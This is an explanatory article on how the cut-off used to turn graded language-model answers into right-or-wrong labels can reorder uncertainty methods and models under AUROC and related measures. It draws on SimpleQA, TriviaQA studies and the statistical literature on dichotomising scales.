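# How the choice of correctness threshold changes conclusions in model evaluations

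## Graded answers, cut-offs and the measures that need a yes or no

In language model evaluation, a cut-off (or correctness threshold), usually written τ, is the lowest score at which an answer counts as correct. Free-text answers can be partly right. For example, an answer may name the right person but give a wrong date, or supply two of the three items requested. Programs that grade such answers often return a number between 0 and 1, but many standard performance measures require each answer to be marked right or wrong. Evaluators therefore use a cut-off to convert the scores into two classes, which statisticians call dichotomising. Moving the cut-off can change which of two methods or models ranks higher, even though the answers stay the same.

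Much of the evidence comes from research on uncertainty methods. Language models produce fluent text whether or not the facts in it are right. An uncertainty method gives each answer a number meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. A simple method uses the probability the model gave to the words it produced. Others draw several answers to the same question and measure how much they disagree. To find out which method works best, researchers need to know which answers were wrong.

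Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, set out the usual workflow in five stages. A model answers a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with reference answers. A correctness function grades each answer. A cut-off, τ, turns each grade into a label of 1 if the grade is at least τ and 0 if it is lower. The uncertainty method scores the same answers, and a summary measure compares those scores with the labels. Evaluators usually pick τ by rule of thumb.

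### One question, four correctness functions

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions built at OpenAI. In one example, the question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, and the reference answer is "Wout Weghorst". One sample response is "Wout Weghorst scored at 83' and 90+11' in that game".

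Exact match scores an answer 1 if it equals the reference, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles, and 0 otherwise. The response contains extra words, so it scores 0.

Token F1 compares the words in the two texts and ignores their order. Precision is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, here 2 of 10. Recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, here 2 of 2. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which equals twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts, here 4/12, or 0.33.

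ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that the answer and reference share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, note that work on uncertainty typically uses the F1 form of ROUGE-L, which falls as the answer gets longer. The common software splits "90+11" into two words, so the score is 4/13, or 0.31. Unlike token F1, ROUGE-L depends on word order, so "Weghorst, Wout" would get 1.0 on token F1 and 0.5 on ROUGE-L.

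An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade another model's answer. The SimpleQA judge receives the answer and a reference answer, and returns "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". A response passes if it is graded "correct", which means that it fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it. Wei and colleagues checked 300 graded responses by hand and disagreed with the judge on two.

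| Response | Exact match | Token F1 | ROUGE-L | SimpleQA grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wout Weghorst | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | correct |
| Wout Weghorst scored at 83' and 90+11' in that game | 0 | 0.33 | 0.31 | correct |
| Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | incorrect |
| Virgil van Dijk | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | incorrect |

Both word-overlap scores rank the false answer with two names above the true full sentence, so no cut-off can accept the true answer and reject the false one. On ROUGE-L, both responses pass at 0.3, only the false one passes at 0.5, and neither passes above 0.5. The grading function and the cut-off are therefore separate choices, though papers often report them together as "the correctness metric". A good function with a badly placed cut-off will also produce bad labels.

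Using an LLM judge does not always remove the need for a cut-off either. The judge in *Generating with Confidence* (2023) returns a correctness score between 0 and 1. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) uses a language-inference model to estimate the probability that one statement follows from another, and requires that probability to reach a cut-off γ. Even when a judge returns only verdicts, its instructions set the boundary between them. SimpleQA counts any answer that contradicts the reference as "incorrect", even if the answer is hedged, and a more forgiving prompt would no longer count some of those answers as incorrect.

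Changing how answers are judged correct can reverse a result even when there is no graded score that needs a cut-off. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared rules for turning a model's stated confidence into a probability of being right. It used the Brier score, the mean squared difference between that probability and the 0-or-1 label, so lower is better. On 141 answers, the rules selected with exact-match labels beat the model's raw confidence by 0.239 when scored against exact-match labels, but lost to it by 0.103 when scored against human labels.

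The choice of correctness label can change which confidence rule scores better. One answer was right but worded differently from the reference. Its raw confidence was 1.00, and a recalibrated rule gave it 0.72. Exact match labels the answer 0, so the squared gaps between confidence and label are 1.00 and 0.52, and the recalibrated rule scores much better. With the human label of 1, the gaps are 0 and 0.08, and the recalibrated rule scores worse. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 answers that the annotators judged correct and accepted none of the 26 they judged wrong, so each of its errors favoured whichever rule had less confidence in the answer.

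The effect was much smaller when Feng and colleagues repeated the procedure on fresh questions. The selected rule lost by 0.017 under human labels, with an interval that included zero. That figure excludes 32 responses in which the model did not commit to an answer. If those count as failures, the gap rises to 0.051 and the interval excludes zero. Evaluators therefore have to decide whether to count "I don't know" as correct, count it as incorrect, or leave it out.

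### AUROC as a count of pairs

The commonest summary measure in this field is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets lower uncertainty than a randomly chosen incorrect one. To compute it, pair every correct answer with every incorrect answer and count the pairs in the right order:

AUROC = (pairs in which the correct answer has the lower uncertainty) ÷ (number of correct answers × number of incorrect answers)

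Ties usually count as half. A value of 1.0 means every correct answer ranks ahead of every incorrect one, and random scores would give 0.5.

The name comes from a calculation that looks different. An evaluator chooses an uncertainty level, flags every answer above it, and records the share of incorrect answers this catches and the share of correct answers it flags by mistake. After repeating this for every possible level, the evaluator plots one share against the other and measures the area under the curve. *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*, an introduction to the method for clinical diagnosis, reports that Hanley and McNeil showed in 1982 that the area is equivalent to a rank statistic, the Wilcoxon U. In that setting, the two classes are people with and without the disease.

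Graded answers must be split into correct and incorrect before AUROC can be calculated, whether from the curve or from pairs. The curve is drawn from shares of the correct and incorrect answers, and each pair contains one answer from each class. AUROC cannot use the fact that an answer graded 0.6 is slightly better than one graded 0.5. If the cut-off falls between the two grades, the pair counts as much as a pair graded 1.0 and 0.0. Otherwise, the pair is left out.

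Huang and colleagues list other measures that need yes-or-no labels. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, works from two classes, as AUROC does. Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence, so each answer must be labelled correct or incorrect. Accuracy also needs labels because it is the base rate, the share of answers that count as correct. It can only fall or stay level as τ rises. Some measures use the grades directly or average over many cut-offs, but they are less common.

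### The cut-off and the decision threshold

AUROC depends on the cut-off for counting an answer as correct, although papers often describe it as "threshold-independent". It is independent only of the decision threshold, the uncertainty level above which a system withholds or flags an answer. Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, use both thresholds in one experiment on models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They count an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score exceeds 0.3. They need the decision threshold for a separate measure, and set it on validation data at the level that maximises the share of incorrect answers flagged minus the share of correct answers flagged.

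AUROC depends on the ROUGE-L cut-off of 0.3, which fixes the labels before the calculation begins, but not on the decision threshold, because the curve covers every possible value of that threshold. Published work has used ROUGE-L cut-offs from 0.1 to 1.0. The cut-off τ also affects the decision threshold, because changing τ changes which answers count as incorrect and therefore where the widest margin lies.

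Using a cut-off is in some tension with the theory in the same paper. Zhu and colleagues define correctness as a quantity that can take any value from 0 to 1, and the ideal uncertainty score as the expected shortfall from 1. A method that estimated this shortfall well would separate an answer with a correctness of 0.9 from one with 0.4. With the cut-off at 0.3, both answers count as correct, so separating them does not raise the method's AUROC.

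A decision threshold set on one collection of questions can work poorly on another. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 uncertainty methods by setting the threshold to catch a target share of the wrong answers on one collection, then measuring how far the share caught on new questions strayed from that target. One method asks the model whether its own answer is true. With Llama-3-8B on trivia questions, this method's average gap from the target was 0.035 when the threshold was set on other trivia questions and 0.255 when it was set on school mathematics problems. A single LLM judge labelled every answer as either correct or incorrect, so the experiment does not show how a different definition of "correct" would have affected the 19 methods.

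### Six answers and two methods

A complete rank reversal, where moving only the cut-off changes which of two methods scores higher, can occur even in a small invented example. Six answers have these grades: a 1.0, b 0.9, c 0.6, d 0.5, e 0.2 and f 0.0. Method A orders them from most to least confident as c, d, a, b, e, f, and method B orders them as a, b, e, f, c, d.

With the cut-off at 0.3, answers a, b, c and d are now correct and e and f are incorrect, which gives 4 × 2 = 8 pairs. Method A ranks all four correct answers above both incorrect ones, so it orders all 8 pairs correctly and its AUROC is 1.0. Method B ranks a and b above e and f but ranks c and d below them, so it orders only 4 of the 8 pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

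Moving the cut-off to 0.8 swaps the two methods' AUROC values. Only a and b are now correct, so there are 2 × 4 = 8 pairs. Method B ranks both above the other four and gets 8 of 8 pairs right. Method A ranks them above e and f but below c and d, so it gets 4 of 8.

| Cut-off τ | Correct answers | Base rate | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | a, b, c, d, e | 5/6 | 5/5 = 1.00 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
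| 0.3 | a, b, c, d | 4/6 | 8/8 = 1.00 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| 0.55 | a, b, c | 3/6 | 7/9 = 0.78 | 7/9 = 0.78 |
| 0.8 | a, b | 2/6 | 4/8 = 0.50 | 8/8 = 1.00 |
| 0.95 | a | 1/6 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 5/5 = 1.00 |

Six answers make fifteen possible pairs, and AUROC uses eight of them at a cut-off of 0.3 and eight at 0.8. Four of these pairs, a and b against e and f, are the same at both cut-offs, and both methods rank all four correctly. The other four compare the middling answers, c and d, with the bad ones at 0.3, where method A is strong, and with the good ones at 0.8, where method B is strong. The cut-off therefore determines which of these skills the test measures. Method A is the better choice for an application in which a half-right answer is harmless, and method B is better when only a fully right answer will do.

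If one method had ordered all six answers by grade, it would score 1.0 at every cut-off and no other method could overtake it. Rankings can reverse when imperfect methods make mistakes in different parts of the scale.

### Which conclusions are at stake

The choice of correctness function and cut-off most directly affects rankings of uncertainty methods. In one test by Huang and colleagues, a method based on the probability of the answer's words looked worse than its rivals at cut-offs below 0.2 and best above 0.8. The ranking also changed when Santilli and colleagues varied the correctness function instead. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) adds that a researcher could pick the function that makes a favoured method look best. Such choices also seem to explain some contradictions in the literature. *On the Protocol for Evaluating Uncertainty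 in Generative Question-Answering Tasks* attributes conflicting results in earlier papers to the fact that a word-overlap grade and certain uncertainty methods both vary with answer length.

Hallucination detectors, which try to identify fluent but false output, face the same problem when evaluators define a hallucination as an incorrect answer, as Bakman and colleagues do. In the six-answer case, the half-true answers c and d count as correct at a cut-off of 0.3 and as hallucinations at 0.8. A detector that flagged only e and f would get a perfect score at 0.3 but miss two of the four hallucinations at 0.8.

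The cut-off can also change how models rank, as SimpleQA's results for models from 2024 show. Its three grades have a natural order, with "not attempted" between "incorrect" and "correct". If only correct answers pass, GPT-4o leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 38.2% to 28.9%. If "not attempted" also passes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads by 63.9% to 39.2%, and Claude 3 Haiku, which answered only 5.1% of the questions correctly, is ahead of both with 80.4%. Few evaluators would want that lower cut-off, but Wei and colleagues also discuss a score that gives one point for a correct answer, nothing for declining and minus p for a wrong one. On their figures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet overtakes GPT-4o when p exceeds about 0.38.

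## What clinical statistics and school testing found about cutting a scale in two

Psychologists, medical statisticians and school-testing experts studied dichotomising, or cutting a scale in two, decades before anyone used it to grade language models. They found that it discards information, so a study needs more cases to detect the same relationship. They also found that the position of the cut can change how two groups compare, and that adding more cases doesn't fix this.

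### How much information a cut discards

Take a graded score, X, and a second measurement, Y, with a correlation of r between them. (Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line.) Now replace X with a label that is 1 above a cut-off and 0 below it. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, showed that if X and Y are jointly normal, the label's correlation with Y is only r multiplied by

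φ(z) ÷ √(p(1 − p))

Here p is the share of cases above the cut-off, z is the cut-off's distance from the mean in standard deviations, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at that point.

This result can be derived by scaling X and Y to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The covariance between the label and X is then the average of their product. That product is X for cases above the cut-off z and 0 for the rest. If X is normal, the average is the integral of xφ(x) from z upwards, which equals φ(z) because the slope of the normal curve at x is −xφ(x). The label's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), as for any 0-or-1 variable, so dividing φ(z) by this gives its correlation with X. Since Y equals rX plus noise that is independent of X, the label's correlation with Y is r times its correlation with X.

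| Cut-off, in standard deviations from the mean | Share above | Part of the correlation that remains | Sample needed, relative to uncut scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.798 | 1.6 times |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.762 | 1.7 times |
| 1.0 | 16% | 0.662 | 2.3 times |
| 1.28 | 10% | 0.585 | 2.9 times |
| 1.5 | 7% | 0.519 | 3.7 times |

The last column is 1 divided by the square of the remaining part, since the sample needed to detect a weak correlation is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the correlation's square. Cohen's calculation gives nearly the same result. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30 at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs 84 cases with the original scores and 133 after a cut at the mean. If only 10% of cases were above the cut-off, the researcher would need about 250.

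Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, compare cutting a variable at the median to throwing away a third of the data. They add that splitting it into four or five groups loses much less information than splitting it into two. A cut also distorts the differences between patients, because it separates two who fall just either side of it and groups one just above it with the patient who has the highest value in the study.

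*On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) gives an example with 50 simulated cases. Two variables had a correlation of 0.30, with a p-value of 0.03. Splitting one variable at the median lowered the correlation to 0.21 and raised the p-value to 0.15, so by the usual standard researchers would report a relationship before the split but not after it.

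Clinical trials seem to lose information this way. In *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information*, Erik van Zwet (2026) describes a study he did with Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell of 21,435 randomised trials, 66% of which had a yes-or-no outcome. Those trials had larger samples on average than trials with numerical outcomes, but also larger standard errors and fewer statistically significant results. Some outcomes, such as death, really are yes-or-no, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of cutting. But in many of the trials, the researchers had created the two classes from a numerical measurement and could have avoided the loss.

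Cutting a noisy score into high and low leaves the measurement error in the data and adds rounding error. Some researchers defend the cut by arguing that a noisy score can at least be trusted to separate high from low, which would make the label more reliable than the score. MacCallum and colleagues tested this with simulated scores and found that the label was less reliable. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences rather than measurement error. It fell from 0.80 to between 0.50 and 0.60 after a median split, depending on how they defined the true value behind the label.

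The exact figures assume that scores follow a normal distribution. Cohen estimated that the part of the correlation left after the cut could be 1% to 15% higher in real data. Grades of language model answers can be much further from normal, with many at exactly 0 or 1. A cut loses almost no information when nearly all the grades are at those two ends, and it loses the most when many answers are partly right.

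### What the loss does to a ranking

The multiplier depends on the cut-off and not on Y. Suppose Y is an uncertainty method's score, and two methods' scores correlate with the grades of the same answers at strengths of 0.45 and 0.35. If 10% of the answers pass, the correlations shrink to 0.26 and 0.20. The better method's lead falls from 0.10 to 0.06, so random variation could more easily reverse the ranking.

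Comparing methods across benchmarks is less safe because the base rates can differ. If one method has a correlation of 0.45 on a benchmark where 10% of answers pass, and another has 0.35 on a benchmark where half pass, their correlations would appear to be 0.26 and 0.28. The weaker method would look better only because more answers passed on its benchmark.

AUROC can instead rise when the cut-off becomes stricter. Under the same normal model, a method with a correlation of 0.4 has an AUROC of about 0.68 when half the answers pass and about 0.72 when 10% pass. It rises because the few answers that pass a strict cut-off are, on average, further from the rest. The estimate also becomes noisier, since only 100 of every 1,000 answers count as correct. An AUROC of 0.72 at one cut-off is therefore not evidence of a better method than 0.68 at another.

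Chance can also make a cut look helpful. MacCallum and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of 50 cases from a population with a correlation of 0.30. A median split raised the correlation in 2,430 of the samples, although it can only lower the correlation in the population. With 300 cases per sample, the number fell to 434. A researcher who tries several cut-offs and keeps the most convincing one will often select results produced by chance. Altman and Royston warn that this practice exaggerates the difference between the groups and makes confidence intervals too narrow. They prefer a round number, the median or a cut-off from earlier studies, even though none of these is ideal.

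Moving a shared cut-off would therefore not reverse a ranking of methods if data were unlimited and the relationships were straight-line. The ranking reversed in the six-answer example because neither method had a straight-line relationship with the grades.

### Gaps that grow or shrink with the cut-off

Comparisons of pass rates are more fragile, because the size of a gap can depend on the cut-off even when the scores are normally distributed and the samples are huge. School-testing experts in the United States faced this problem because public reports often give the percentage of students who are "proficient". *The problem with "proficiency"* (Ho, 2008) examines the limitations of such figures under the federal school law No Child Left Behind.

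The problem is easiest to see by plotting each group's cumulative distribution, a curve showing the share of students below every possible score. Holland (2002), in *Two Measures of Change in the Gaps Between the CDFs*, measures the gap between two such curves in two ways. The vertical distance at a given score is the difference between the groups in the percentage of students above that cut-off. The horizontal distance at a given percentage is the difference in score at that percentile, such as between the two groups' 30th percentiles. Holland showed that if both curves simply shift a little to the left or right, as they often do in real data, the two measures can easily disagree about whether the gap has grown.

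Suppose scores in a higher group have a mean of 0.5 and scores in a lower group have a mean of 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. Every student then gains 0.5. The gap between the means is 0.5 before and after, but the gap in pass rates depends on the cut-off:

| Cut-off | Pass rates before (higher, lower) | Gap before | Pass rates after (higher, lower) | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 15.9%, 6.7% | 9.2 points | 30.9%, 15.9% | 15.0 points |
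| 0.5 | 50.0%, 30.9% | 19.1 points | 69.1%, 50.0% | 19.1 points |
| −0.5 | 84.1%, 69.1% | 15.0 points | 93.3%, 84.1% | 9.2 points |

An analyst using the highest cut-off would report that the gap had widened by about 6 points, while one using the lowest would report that it had narrowed by about 6. A group's pass rate rises by the share of its students who started just below the cut-off and crossed it. With the cut-off at 1.5, those students started between 1.0 and 1.5 and make up 15% of the higher group and 9% of the lower. With the cut-off at −0.5, they started between −1.0 and −0.5 and make up 9% of the higher group and 15% of the lower.

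The size of a trend within one group also depends on the cut-off. The lower group's gain of 0.5 appears as 9 points at the highest cut-off, 19 at the middle one and 15 at the lowest. If the two groups were language models and a better prompt raised all their grades equally, the stronger model's lead would seem to grow under a strict cut-off and shrink under a lenient one.

One correction for this case is to convert each pass rate into the distance between the cut-off and the group's mean on a normal curve. A pass rate of 15.9% puts the cut-off 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, and a rate of 6.7% puts it 1.5 above, so the two means differ by 0.5 standard deviations. The same calculation gives 0.5 in every row of the table, before and after the gain. The correction works only if both groups have normally distributed scores with the same spread, which pass rates at a single cut-off cannot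 confirm.

*Testing Experts Develop New Method of Presenting Achievement-Gap Data* (Olson, 2002) reports a real case that Holland charted, using one state's fourth-grade mathematics scores from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federally funded test. In 1996, more than half of the students eligible for free school lunches scored below the "basic" level, compared with about 23% of other students. By 2000, the shares were about 40% and 15%. The gap at that cut-off therefore fell from at least 27 percentage points to about 25, a small change given that the figures are rounded.

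The full curves gave stronger evidence. At the 30th percentile, the difference fell from 26 points on the NAEP scale to 20, and Holland's chart showed a smaller gap in 2000 across the range of scores. The pass rates also showed the gap narrowing, but on their own they could not rule out that the "basic" cutoff just happened to fall where the gap looked smaller. Olson also notes that the share of students reaching a standard can stay the same while scores below it rise substantially.

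School test results are still reported as percentages of proficient students, but the meaning of "proficient" varies. FutureEd's *The New NAEP Scores Highlight a Standards Gap in Many States* reports that far fewer students reached "proficient" on the 2024 NAEP tests than on many states' own exams that year. Because the tests and the cut-offs both differ, the comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from the cut-offs.

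### When one group leads at every cut-off

In the worked example, the higher-scoring group had the higher pass rate at all three cut-offs, and only the size of its lead changed. In general, which group leads can depend on the cut-off only if the two cumulative distributions cross. One group does at least as well at every cut-off exactly when they do not cross, a condition statisticians call stochastic dominance.

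For the proof, let F(τ) be the share of the first group that scores below the cut-off τ, and let G(τ) be the same share for the second group. The pass rates are then 1 − F(τ) and 1 − G(τ), so the group with the lower curve at τ has the higher pass rate there. If the curves never cross, although they may touch, one group's pass rate is at least as high as the other's at every cut-off. If they do cross, each group has the higher pass rate at some cut-off.

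A commenter on Erik van Zwet's post gives an example of two groups whose curves cross. Both have a mean of 0, but their standard deviations are 1 and 2.

| Cut-off | Pass rate, standard deviation 1 | Pass rate, standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 69% | 60% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 40% |

The group with the wider spread has more very low scores and more very high ones, so its pass rate is lower under a lenient cut-off and higher under a strict one. The order can still reverse when the other group has a higher mean. If that group's mean rises to 0.5, the two pass rates are equal at a cut-off of 1.0 instead of 0. At a cut-off of 2.0, 7% of that group passes, compared with 16% of the group with the wider spread.

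The cumulative curves of any two normal distributions with different spreads cross exactly once, at the point that lies the same number of standard deviations above or below both means. If the spreads are nearly equal and the means are not, that point is so far out that almost no scores reach it. A crossing matters only if it falls where someone might reasonably put the cut-off. In a small sample, two or three cases may also make the curves cross at the extremes.

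A model that dominates another, doing at least as well at every cut-off, also has at least as high an average grade. This is because an answer graded 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 passes at 70% of the possible cut-offs, so a model's average grade equals its pass rate averaged over all cut-offs. A higher average does not imply dominance, as the group with the mean of 0.5 shows. Comparing averages gives a single winner even when the curves cross, because the average weights every part of the scale equally. Dominance depends only on the order of the grades, so stretching part of the scale does not change it.

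This rule can rank models by pass rate, but it cannot rank uncertainty methods tested on the same answers, because every method has the same grades. For these methods, the equivalent check is to compute AUROC at every cut-off.

### Arguments for cutting anyway

Researchers have kept dichotomising despite this criticism. MacCallum and colleagues reviewed 958 articles published in three psychology journals from 1998 to 2000 and found that 110 had split at least one numerical measure in two. Only about a fifth of those 110 gave a reason.

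The best evidence in favour of cutting a scale in two comes from Farrington and Loeber's *Some benefits of dichotomization in psychiatric and criminological research* (2000). They used data on 506 boys aged 13 and 14 in Pittsburgh to find which factors best explained delinquency, first with the original measures and then after cutting them in two. Neither the cutting nor the choice of split greatly affected which factors they found mattered most. They also argue that a wide audience can understand results for two classes, and that correlation makes assumptions that most variables in their field violate.

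This evidence is useful because it concerns a ranking, which largely held. Theory predicts this when relationships are roughly linear. If a researcher cuts two normal variables at their medians, a correlation of r becomes 2 arcsin(r)/π, a formula MacCallum and colleagues use to correct an error in Cohen's paper. The result rises with r, so the strongest factor remains the strongest. But one dataset cannot show how often rankings hold elsewhere, and the Pittsburgh result gives no reason to expect them to hold when relationships are curved.

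DeCoster, Iselin and Gallucci (2009), in *A Conceptual and Empirical Examination of Justifications for Dichotomization*, collected reasons more systematically. They asked 66 researchers who had published work with dichotomised variables why they did it, and asked 53 authors from a methods journal when it might help. They then tested many of the answers in simulations. The original measures did better in most conditions and never did substantially worse, but the dichotomised versions matched or beat them in some situations.

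A more principled defence is that the cut-off marks a real decision. Doctors have to treat a patient or not, and Altman and Royston accept that labels such as "hypertensive" are helpful in practice. But a yes-or-no decision does not require yes-or-no data. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guide for cancer researchers, likewise states that statistical analysis does not need the categories that decisions do. A commenter on van Zwet's post gives the example of an Olympic coach, who must either pick a runner or not but still uses a stopwatch that shows the time, not just "fast" or "slow".

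Senn (2003) points out that blood pressure matters because it predicts strokes, kidney damage and heart disease, and argues that the full measurement predicts them better than a label based on a threshold. Doctors may start treatment at a particular reading even though the risk need not jump there.

The argument is stronger when the pass rate is what matters. A treatment might barely change average blood pressure but reduce its spread, and so bring more patients below a dangerous level. A comparison of averages would miss this. The commenter who gave the crossing pair illustrated the problem by changing one mean to 0.001 and putting the cut-off at −0.5. Comparing pass rates would then need 443 people in each group, while comparing means would need about 39 million. Van Zwet had said earlier in the exchange that whether it is good to detect a difference in spread depends on the context. Comparing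 pass rates is still not a general improvement, since moving the cut-off to 0.5 reverses which group has more people above it.

Keeping the scores can help even then. If they are normally distributed, a researcher can estimate the pass rate from their mean and standard deviation. When the cut-off is near the median, this requires a sample about 64% as large as counting passes would for the same precision. If the scores are not normally distributed, the estimate may be biased, and a plain count is safer.

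A cut-off can separate people who improved by the same amount, which weakens another defence of cutting a scale in two, that the two classes are real groups. In clinical trials, researchers often label patients who improve by a set amount "responders" and compare their numbers. *Should responder analyses be conducted on continuous outcomes?* (Abugov, Clark and colleagues, 2023) cautions against this practice. The label can suggest that the treatment worked for some patients and not for others. In the school example, every student gained exactly 0.5, but only 9% of the lower group crossed the highest cut-off. Calling those students responders would imply that the others had gained nothing.

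MacCallum and colleagues accept two situations in which real groups could justify a cut, and expect both to be rare. In one, a separate statistical analysis finds two distinct types of people and a score that divides them. In the other, many cases fall at one end of the scale. If a survey asks how many cigarettes people smoke a day, for example, the many zeros separate non-smokers from smokers. That cut still hides how much the smokers smoke. For seizures and migraines, van Zwet suggests avoiding this kind of loss by comparing the share of patients who have none, then comparing the numbers among those who have some. The same approach fits graded answers with many zeros, where one analysis could count the zeros and another could compare the remaining grades.

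Statisticians disagree more about curved relationships. *Breaking up is Hard to Do* (2002) allows a cut when a relationship is nonlinear or the scores are highly skewed. Cohen would model the curve instead, and Altman and Royston object that splitting the scores into two groups hides its shape. Cohen's position seems stronger, because a cut loses little only if the relationship jumps at one point and is flat on either side. A researcher needs the uncut scores to check whether it has that shape.

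Cutting a scale for graded answers in two is easiest to defend when partial success is worth nothing. A door code with one wrong digit does not open the door, so full marks are a natural cut-off. A cut-off at a ROUGE-L score of 0.3 is much harder to defend, because an answer's usefulness does not change between 0.29 and 0.31.

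## Trivia questions: moving the ROUGE-L cut-off reorders uncertainty methods

Huang and colleagues found a rank reversal among uncertainty methods on real data when they computed AUROC at many ROUGE-L cut-offs for one fixed set of answers. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, answered 11,322 questions from TriviaQA, a benchmark of quiz questions with short answers. The researchers repeated parts of the study with Llama 2, a family of open-weight models from Meta. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so the results are weak evidence about which uncertainty method works best today. They are better evidence about the effect of the cut-off, because only the cut-off varied.

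### The six measures

Negative log-likelihood uses only the answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each token a probability, p. Negative log-likelihood is the sum of −ln(p) over the answer's tokens. For example, a two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 gets 0.11 + 0.69 = 0.80.

Semantic entropy compares several answers that the model gives to the same question. It groups answers that mean the same thing, estimates each group's probability, p, and adds up −p ln(p) over the groups. The result is 0 if every answer has the same meaning and 0.69 if two meanings are equally likely.

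Three measures from *Generating with Confidence* also use several answers. A language-inference model scores how strongly each pair of answers agrees, from 0 to 1. The degree measure is 1 minus the average agreement. The eigenvalue measure estimates how many separate meanings the answers contain. Eccentricity represents the answers as points, with similar answers close together, and measures how far the points spread from their centre.

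For verbalised confidence, the researchers simply asked the model how sure it was of its answer, from 0% to 100%.

### How the ranking changed

Huang and colleagues found the reversal mentioned earlier when they plotted each measure's AUROC against the cut-off. Negative log-likelihood looked worse than the other measures at cut-offs below 0.2 and was the best of the six above 0.8. They saw no principled way to choose between these cut-offs.

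They did not test why the order changed, but a possible reason is how the measures are defined. Negative log-likelihood depends on the probability of the exact wording, while semantic entropy and the three agreement measures mostly ignore wording. A strict ROUGE-L cut-off requires nearly the same words as the reference, so it should favour negative log-likelihood. Answer length may also contribute, since it affects both ROUGE-L and negative log-likelihood.

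One example question is what provoked the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador. The reference answer is "a football match", and GPT-3.5 answered "A soccer match", which is right but has a ROUGE-L score of only 0.67. The answer's uncertainty was at the 71st percentile under negative log-likelihood and the 54th under semantic entropy. With a cut-off of 0.2, the answer counts as correct, so the lower uncertainty helps semantic entropy's AUROC. With a cut-off of 0.8, it counts as incorrect, so the higher uncertainty helps negative log-likelihood's AUROC.

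Another example shows the opposite. The question asks which two musical notes have no flats, the reference is "c and f", and GPT-3.5 answered "B and F". This answer is wrong but also scores 0.67. Negative log-likelihood put it at the 69th percentile and semantic entropy at the 90th, so a strict cut-off favours semantic entropy here. Testing the explanation would require comparing the measures on all the answers with middling scores.

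### Why a few middling answers are enough

Most ROUGE-L scores on TriviaQA are close to 0 or 1, because a short answer usually either matches the reference or shares no words with it. Moving the cut-off therefore relabels few answers, but this can still reverse the ranking of methods that perform similarly.

Suppose that 60 of 100 answers are good, 30 are bad and 10 are in between. A wording-based method and a meaning-based method both order 80% of the good–bad pairs correctly. They differ only on the ten middling answers:

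| | Wording-based | Meaning-based |
|---|---|---|
| Good–bad pairs in the right order | 80% | 80% |
| Middling–bad pairs in the right order | 50% | 70% |
| Good–middling pairs in the right order | 80% | 60% |
| AUROC if middling answers count as correct | 0.757 | 0.786 |
| AUROC if middling answers count as incorrect | 0.800 | 0.750 |

AUROC uses 1,800 good–bad pairs under either cut-off. The lenient cut-off adds 300 middling–bad pairs, while the strict one adds 600 good–middling pairs. Only a tenth of the answers in these invented figures are middling, but they determine which method ranks first.

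Grades are more spread out on Meadow, where the model has to write titles for 1,000 abstracts of COVID-19 papers. Huang and colleagues graded each title by its word overlap with the real one and found that the AUROC results depended heavily on the cut-off. Two good titles for the same paper may share only half their words, so many grades fall in the middle and moving the cut-off relabels more answers. Longer and more open-ended tasks are likely to have the same problem, since a model can word a good answer in many ways.

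### The same problem with other summary measures

The order also changed for two other common measures, AUARC and AUPRC. AUARC is the area under the accuracy–rejection curve. To draw the curve, an evaluator discards the most uncertain answers a few at a time and plots the accuracy of the rest against the share discarded. Some papers plot the error rate instead. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), which catalogues these measures, notes that the area under the error curve is 1 minus AUARC, so the two are equivalent.

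To draw the precision–recall curve for AUPRC, the evaluator accepts answers in order from least to most uncertain. At each step, precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct answers that the evaluator has accepted.

Huang and colleagues' appendix plots both areas across cut-offs, covering GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, TriviaQA and Meadow, and grades from ROUGE, METEOR (another word-matching score) and a similarity score from the language model BERT. The results were unstable in these settings too, so the problem is not specific to AUROC or ROUGE-L.

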